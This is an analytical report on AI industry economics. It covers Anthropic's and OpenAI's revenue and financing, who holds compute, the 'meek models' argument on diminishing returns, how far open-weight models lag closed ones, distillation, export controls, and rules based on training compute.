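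MarketWatch reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for the tokens they use, so its revenue follows how much customers use its models more closely than what they accomplish with them. Suppose a customer's programmers generated three times as much code but completed only 50% more software. The customer might still be getting a bargain if programmers are expensive, but it would have less reason to triple its spending again. And if part of the current spending is experimentation, customers could cut that part without losing much.

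### Whether investors will keep paying

The case for continued investment starts with fast revenue growth. According to You and Bye, companies with more than $1 billion of revenue very rarely double it in a year, but the two AI companies more than tripled their combined revenue in the first eight months of 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, and that it brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. It then raised over $100 billion by selling shares in November.

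Anthropic has also found lenders. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the company's expansion. Lenders agreed to much of it before Anthropic's revenue surged. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the supported debt pays 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion has no such support and is repaid last, so it pays 8.5%.

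Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. The $4.5 billion lent without outside support is good evidence that some investors will lend against Anthropic's own prospects, but it is half a percent of the company's commitments. Broadcom or Google has promised to cover part of any losses on most of the nearly $50 billion of debt, and both profit from selling chips. If demand for AI fell, they would lose sales while also having to pay out on their guarantees.

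OpenAI's recent experience supports the case for a bust. Dina reports that the company was still struggling in December to close a $20 billion funding round, and that it has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026) says the company was on track by 2028 to use up the $122 billion it raised in March, and that projection predates the higher forecast for 2026. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that investors began selling AI shares in the autumn because they doubted that debt-funded spending would pay off quickly.

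Pedro Santa Cruz of the broker Freedom24, quoted by Periodista Digital, compares Anthropic to the American railways of the 19th century, which owed fixed payments while their prices fell. After the panic of 1893, courts appointed managers to run a quarter of the country's track. AI developers also have fixed commitments and falling prices. Their lenders may be worse off than the railways' lenders were, because track lasts for decades. If chips keep improving by 49% a year, the performance of a chip bought today will cost about 30% as much in three years and 14% as much in five, when Anthropic's lease on the TPUs ends.

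A bust of this kind could happen even if the models kept improving. It would be enough for revenue to double or triple each year when the contracts were based on it quadrupling. OpenAI looks more exposed than Anthropic because it already depends on new funding, but a failure at either company would hurt the suppliers and lenders they share. Santa Cruz suggests watching Anthropic's compute costs as its cheaper long-term capacity arrives. If they stay near 58% of revenue, falling prices are probably offsetting the savings.

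## Whether spending concentrates capability in a few firms

Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments would be easier to justify if the money bought a lead that poorer rivals couldn't close. The argument for such a lead is that performance depends mostly on compute, only a few companies can afford enough of it, and their better models earn the revenue to buy more. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute.

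*Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)*, a forum post, estimates that a frontier training system cost $5–7 billion in 2024, when it consisted of 100,000 H100 chips, and $7–11 billion a year later, when it consisted of 100,000 newer chips. It lists only five companies that had such a system and were trying to build human-level AI: Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. According to the post, the cost is an increasingly insurmountable barrier for any company without an impressive record in AI.

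Chinese developers face this barrier. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Chinese developers can't easily fund the difference from revenue either, since Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together.

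### Who holds the compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025, counting both owned and rented chips.

| Developer | Compute (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
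| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The middle estimates for the five firms add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 12 to 16 million were operating at the time, so the five had roughly 40–50% of the total. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI alone had 20–30%. Much of the rest probably ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, and AI for images, biology and robotics. A newcomer with enough money could in principle outbid some of those users.

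Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the compute they use. A developer can therefore reach the frontier without owning chips, but it then depends on suppliers that may also be competitors. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay xAI, a rival with plenty of chips but fewer customers, up to $15 billion a year for all of the Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2.

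### A fixed budget against a growing one

A large lead in compute may give a firm only a small lead in capability. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that diminishing returns will eventually make the richest developers' advantage very small.

They compare two developers that start level, each with $1,000 for a training run. The "meek" developer keeps spending $1,000, while the frontier developer spends 3.57 times as much every year. Both benefit from chips that do 1.4 times as much per dollar each year and from algorithms that make each operation worth 2.8 times as much. Effective compute therefore grows 3.92-fold a year for the meek developer and 14-fold for the frontier developer. After t years, the difference between their losses is

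gap = A × (3.92^t × C₀)^(−α) − A × (14^t × C₀)^(−α)

C₀ is the starting compute, 10²⁰ FLOP, and the other values come from a version of the Chinchilla law, with A = 1,070 and α = 0.155.

| Years | Frontier budget | Reducible loss, fixed budget | Reducible loss, frontier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.419 | 0.217 | 0.202 |
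| 5 | $580,000 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.012 |

The gap opens at first because the frontier developer improves faster. It closes later because the frontier developer has hardly any reducible loss left to remove, while the meek developer still has some. The gap is widest after

t = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (α × ln 3.57)

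years, which comes to 3.3. With the exponent of 0.178 from the corrected Chinchilla fit, the peak comes after 2.9 years. An exponent of 0.057, close to the one in Kaplan and colleagues' law, delays it to about nine.

The meek developer falls further behind in time even as the gap in loss shrinks. It needs almost ten years to reach the loss that the frontier developer reached after five, and more than 19 years to reach the loss that the frontier developer reached after ten, so its delay grows from under five years to over nine. The ratio between their reducible losses also grows, from 7 after ten years to about 50 after twenty.

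People who only want to use a good model are in a better position than people who want to train one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a user with a fixed price limit per token can run a model that is effectively nine times larger each year. Compute-optimal training compute grows with the square of model size, so a model ten times larger takes 100 times as much compute to train. By this calculation, the user can soon afford the best model available.

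Their evidence from released models is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens came much closer to the best models over time. But the gap between the best models and models of a fixed size, which the researchers used as a rough stand-in for a fixed training budget, stayed constant or grew. MMLU-Pro also has a maximum score, so the best models' lead can't keep growing indefinitely.

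### Test scores and task lengths

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, revise the argument by asking which measures of performance make the gap close. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson are among the authors. They call a measure P "meek" if

P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0

as t grows, where a is the yearly growth in effective compute on a fixed budget and b is the faster growth at the frontier. They call it "mighty" if some gap remains.

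Any measure with a maximum is meek, provided that it never falls as compute grows. Both developers approach a limit, and it has to be the same limit. A measure without a maximum can be meek too, but only if it grows extremely slowly. Suppose performance is the logarithm of compute. The gap is then t × log(b/a), which gets bigger every year. If performance is the logarithm of that logarithm, the gap settles at a constant:

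log(log b / log a)

With b = 14 and a = 3.92, this is 0.66. Fogelson and colleagues prove that, among smoothly growing measures, the gap closes only for those that grow more slowly than log log C. That function grows very slowly, rising only from 3.8 to 4.1 as compute increases ten-million-fold from 10²⁰ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Almost any unbounded measure that has visibly improved with scale is therefore likely to leave a lasting gap.

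The same ability can fall on either side of the boundary. Fogelson and colleagues assume that METR's time horizon doubles every seven months at the frontier and that the fixed-budget developer follows the same path at 55% of the speed. Their constants give these results.

| Years after GPT-4 | Time horizon, frontier | Time horizon, fixed budget | Success on a 4-hour task, frontier | Success on a 4-hour task, fixed budget |
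|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 hours | 22 minutes | 24% | 11% |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 87% | 41% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | 99.9% | 92% |
| 15 | 5.4 million hours | 1,750 hours | 99.999% | 99.5% |

On the four-hour task, the gap rises to about 47 percentage points and then almost disappears, but measured in task length, it grows without limit. A customer who checks the model's work every four hours would eventually have little reason to pay for the frontier model, while a customer who wants to hand over a year-long project would have reason to pay for it. These are illustrations, not forecasts. The curve gives about 4 hours for spring 2026, when METR had already measured at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

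Even on short tasks, a small difference in success rate can matter if the work consists of many of them. With the figures for year ten, the frontier model would complete 100 four-hour tasks in a row about 92% of the time, and the fixed-budget model about once in 4,600 attempts.

Chess is a real example of the difference. A cheap phone can now beat any human player, so a bigger computer doesn't help someone who wants to beat a grandmaster, though it might still help someone who wants to beat another chess program.

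### What the argument assumes

In the $1,000 example, the frontier budget reaches $110 trillion after 20 years, roughly the yearly output of the world economy. The frontier developer would have to slow down long before then. If its budget stopped growing after ten years, its advantage in effective compute would stay at a fixed multiple, and the gap in loss would still close as both developers' chips and algorithms improved. But on an unbounded measure such as task length, the gap in hours could keep growing.

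The assumption that everyone shares the same algorithms matters more. If the meek developer gets only half of each year's algorithmic progress on a logarithmic scale, its algorithms improve 1.67-fold a year instead of 2.8-fold, and the gap in loss after ten years is 0.21 instead of 0.09. Methods that save more compute in large runs than in small ones would also widen the gap. Fogelson and colleagues reply that the gap still closes eventually as long as some progress reaches everyone, but that doesn't help a company decide what to spend next year.

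The original argument also concerns models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Frontier developers now train models through reinforcement learning and on text the models have written themselves. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure that the argument applies to these methods, because a frontier developer may be using them to teach its model different things, not just the same things better.

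Finally, customers sometimes reward a model just for ranking first. If a government gives a whole contract to the model with the highest score, a model that scores 99.1% wins it over one that scores 99.0%. Even a tiny lead on a test with a maximum score could be worth billions of dollars while it lasts. Fogelson and colleagues say their framework can't describe such rewards, because each developer's payoff depends on what its rivals can do.

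### How far behind open-weight models are

The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is the best available measure of how quickly capability spreads. The table collects several estimates.

| Measure | Open-weight models covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI's cyber tests | January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
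| AISI's cyber tests | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI got the four-month figure by taking the best open-weight model on each day and finding the last date on which the leading model wasn't significantly better. The lag rises to six months if the open-weight model must score higher than the leading model. The average gap was 8 ECI points, which frontier models take six to seven months to gain at their recent pace, so six months seems the more natural figure.

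Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, where tuning for public tests doesn't help. Closed developers also don't release all of their best models.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests hacking ability. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best models from February on 70 short tasks. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model from November 2025. The lag was larger on the longer task, which fits the distinction between test scores and task lengths, though AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has few of them.

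A short lag can still leave a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. AISI says that two closed models released in April 2026 made some of the largest jumps it has seen, and that it can't predict from its results whether open-weight models will make similar ones. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities, and that ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled American leaders on key benchmarks. Amodei could still be right, because a model can match its rivals on general benchmarks and be worse at hacking.

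Moonshot and Z.ai don't have fixed budgets, so these lags aren't a direct test of the meek-models argument. If their budgets were fixed and they shared only the industry's common progress, the gap would widen by about 5 or 6 ECI points a year at the Llama rate. It has barely widened since 2023, so these developers must have had larger budgets, help from stronger models, or both.

A constant lag in months can also mean a widening gap in the length of tasks models can handle. If the frontier time horizon doubles every four months, a model four months behind can handle tasks half as long. When the best model can handle 16-hour tasks, the other can handle 8-hour tasks, and a year later the figures are 128 and 64 hours.

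### How developers with less compute catch up

Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model scored 148.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Grok 4, released six and a half months earlier, scored 147.4 but used about 86 times as much compute. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, that would account for less than a factor of three of the gap in compute. The compute estimates are uncertain, but not uncertain enough to explain all of the remaining gap.

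Developers that follow a leader have the advantage of knowing what works. SemiAnalysis divides the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. At the start of each era, one developer makes a discovery and pulls ahead. The others work out what it did, from published papers or from the model's behaviour, and close the gap until the next discovery. In this account, the gap is widest just after each breakthrough, a cycle that a single average lag doesn't show.

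Distillation, in which the follower trains its model on a stronger model's answers, shortens the process further. It is most useful for problems that the follower's model almost never solves. If that model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, a million solutions require 10 trillion tokens, which would cost $40 million at Kimi K2.6's price. A stronger model that nearly always succeeds would need 10 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at Claude Fable 5.2's price. The follower does not have to pay to discover how to solve the problems, because the leader already has.

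Distillation has limits, though. If the leader hides its model's reasoning, the follower may have only the finished answers to train on, and once the follower catches up, it has no stronger model to learn from. Sequoia Capital, an investment firm, argues that distillation mostly helps turn a strong model into a near-frontier one, and that China's success with open-weight models is also due to world-class researchers and substantial compute.

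Everyone who is behind also benefits from cheaper chips and from the falling cost of reaching a given benchmark score. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues found that this cost falls 5- to 10-fold each year. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within about a year.

### What DeepSeek's reported cost leaves out

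DeepSeek is the usual example of a developer that caught up cheaply. In its technical report on V3, the company said training cost about $5.6 million. The figure is plausible. Epoch AI estimates that training V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost $7.4 million at 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, and DeepSeek saved compute by using 8-bit numbers for much of the work.

But $5.6 million is only what it would cost to rent the chips for the final run. DeepSeek said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. If the final run took up 9.6–22.6% of research compute spending, as it did at the companies Denain and Wu studied, V3 required $25 million to $58 million of research compute. That excludes salaries, data and the further training that produced R1.

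Comparing $5.6 million with the $5–7 billion price of a frontier training system is therefore misleading, because the first figure is about two months' rent on a cluster and the second is the price of buying a much larger one, which its owner can use for years. If only the final training runs are compared, DeepSeek was still very efficient, but not a thousand times more efficient than its American rivals.

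### What keeps the leaders ahead

A follower can't copy a model it has no access to. OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, but the company could still learn from the model and use it internally. If developers hold back more of their strongest models, the measured lag will understate the real one, and followers will have weaker models to learn from.

Followers also have less compute for experiments. A developer that copies a known method can skip most of the failed attempts, but it needs large experiments of its own to find something new. Companies with more compute are therefore more likely to start the next era in SemiAnalysis' account, even if others catch up within months.

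American export controls, which restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, are meant to widen this difference. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies owned. It also estimates that their share had fallen. These estimates exclude chips that Chinese companies may rent abroad.

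How long controls hold a rival back depends on whether the rival needs to reach a fixed level or match an opponent. If controls leave a developer with a tenth of the compute it would otherwise have, and its effective compute grows 3.92-fold a year, it will reach any given level of effective compute about 20 months late. If only the level matters, as it would for automating a routine attack, the controls delay the rival by those 20 months. If the two sides are using their models against each other, the side with ten times the compute may keep its advantage for as long as the controls work.

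To compete for customers, a developer needs enough chips to run its model, even if the model is as good as its rivals'. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve its products. A developer with a tenth as many chips can serve far fewer people, or run far fewer agents on its own research. Releasing the weights partly solves this, because customers can run the model on chips the developer doesn't own, but the developer then gives up much of the revenue it would need to buy more compute.

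Cheaper models may be enough to keep prices down for routine work, so the leaders' advantage is safest on jobs that no cheaper model can do yet. Axios quotes Mozilla's chief technology officer as saying that cheaper models are good enough for many everyday tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. AISI found a similar difference on hacking tasks that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved. At advertised prices, an average task cost $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

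### Rules based on training compute

Governments have used training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. Gundlach and colleagues report thresholds of 10²⁶ FLOP in the United States and 10²⁵ in the European Union, as of 2025. Regulators can estimate compute before anyone has tested the model. Few developers can afford to cross these thresholds, so the rules affect only a handful of companies.

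Regulating models above a compute threshold works well if the danger comes from abilities that keep growing with compute. The most dangerous models will then be among the largest, and regulators can raise the threshold as the largest models use more compute. They would supervise a few very powerful companies, which is easier than supervising thousands, but those companies would also decide who can use the strongest models and on what terms.

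A regulatory threshold on training compute works badly if the danger begins at a fixed level of capability. When algorithms become 2.8 times more efficient each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP to train needs only 10²⁵ after 2.2 years, or after 1.3 years if they become six times more efficient each year. After four and a half years at the slower rate, 10²⁴ FLOP is enough, which costs about $2 million at current prices. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but would soon have to watch very many developers.

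Kimi K2.5 is already below both thresholds if Epoch AI's estimate of its compute is right, yet it scores slightly higher than Grok 4, which is above them. Distillation makes the problem worse because the compute used to train the stronger model doesn't count towards the total for the model trained to imitate it.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest regulating data, algorithms and research breakthroughs instead, or greatly expanding the monitoring of AI systems. Each would be more intrusive than a rule for a few large companies. They also describe a "governance window", the period when only a few organisations have a dangerous ability and can study it before it spreads. Heavy spending by a careful developer could lengthen this window, but it would give that developer more power while the window lasts.

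AISI's results suggest that defenders against hacking have a window of four to seven months to find and fix weaknesses. Some fixes may also help attackers. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after such a discovery, because other people already have copies.

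According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks applies to certain closed frontier models but reportedly doesn't yet cover open-weight ones. Reviewing closed models can warn defenders about coming cyber risks, but to decide whether a particular open-weight release is safe, someone would have to test that model before its developer publishes the weights, however little compute went into training it.
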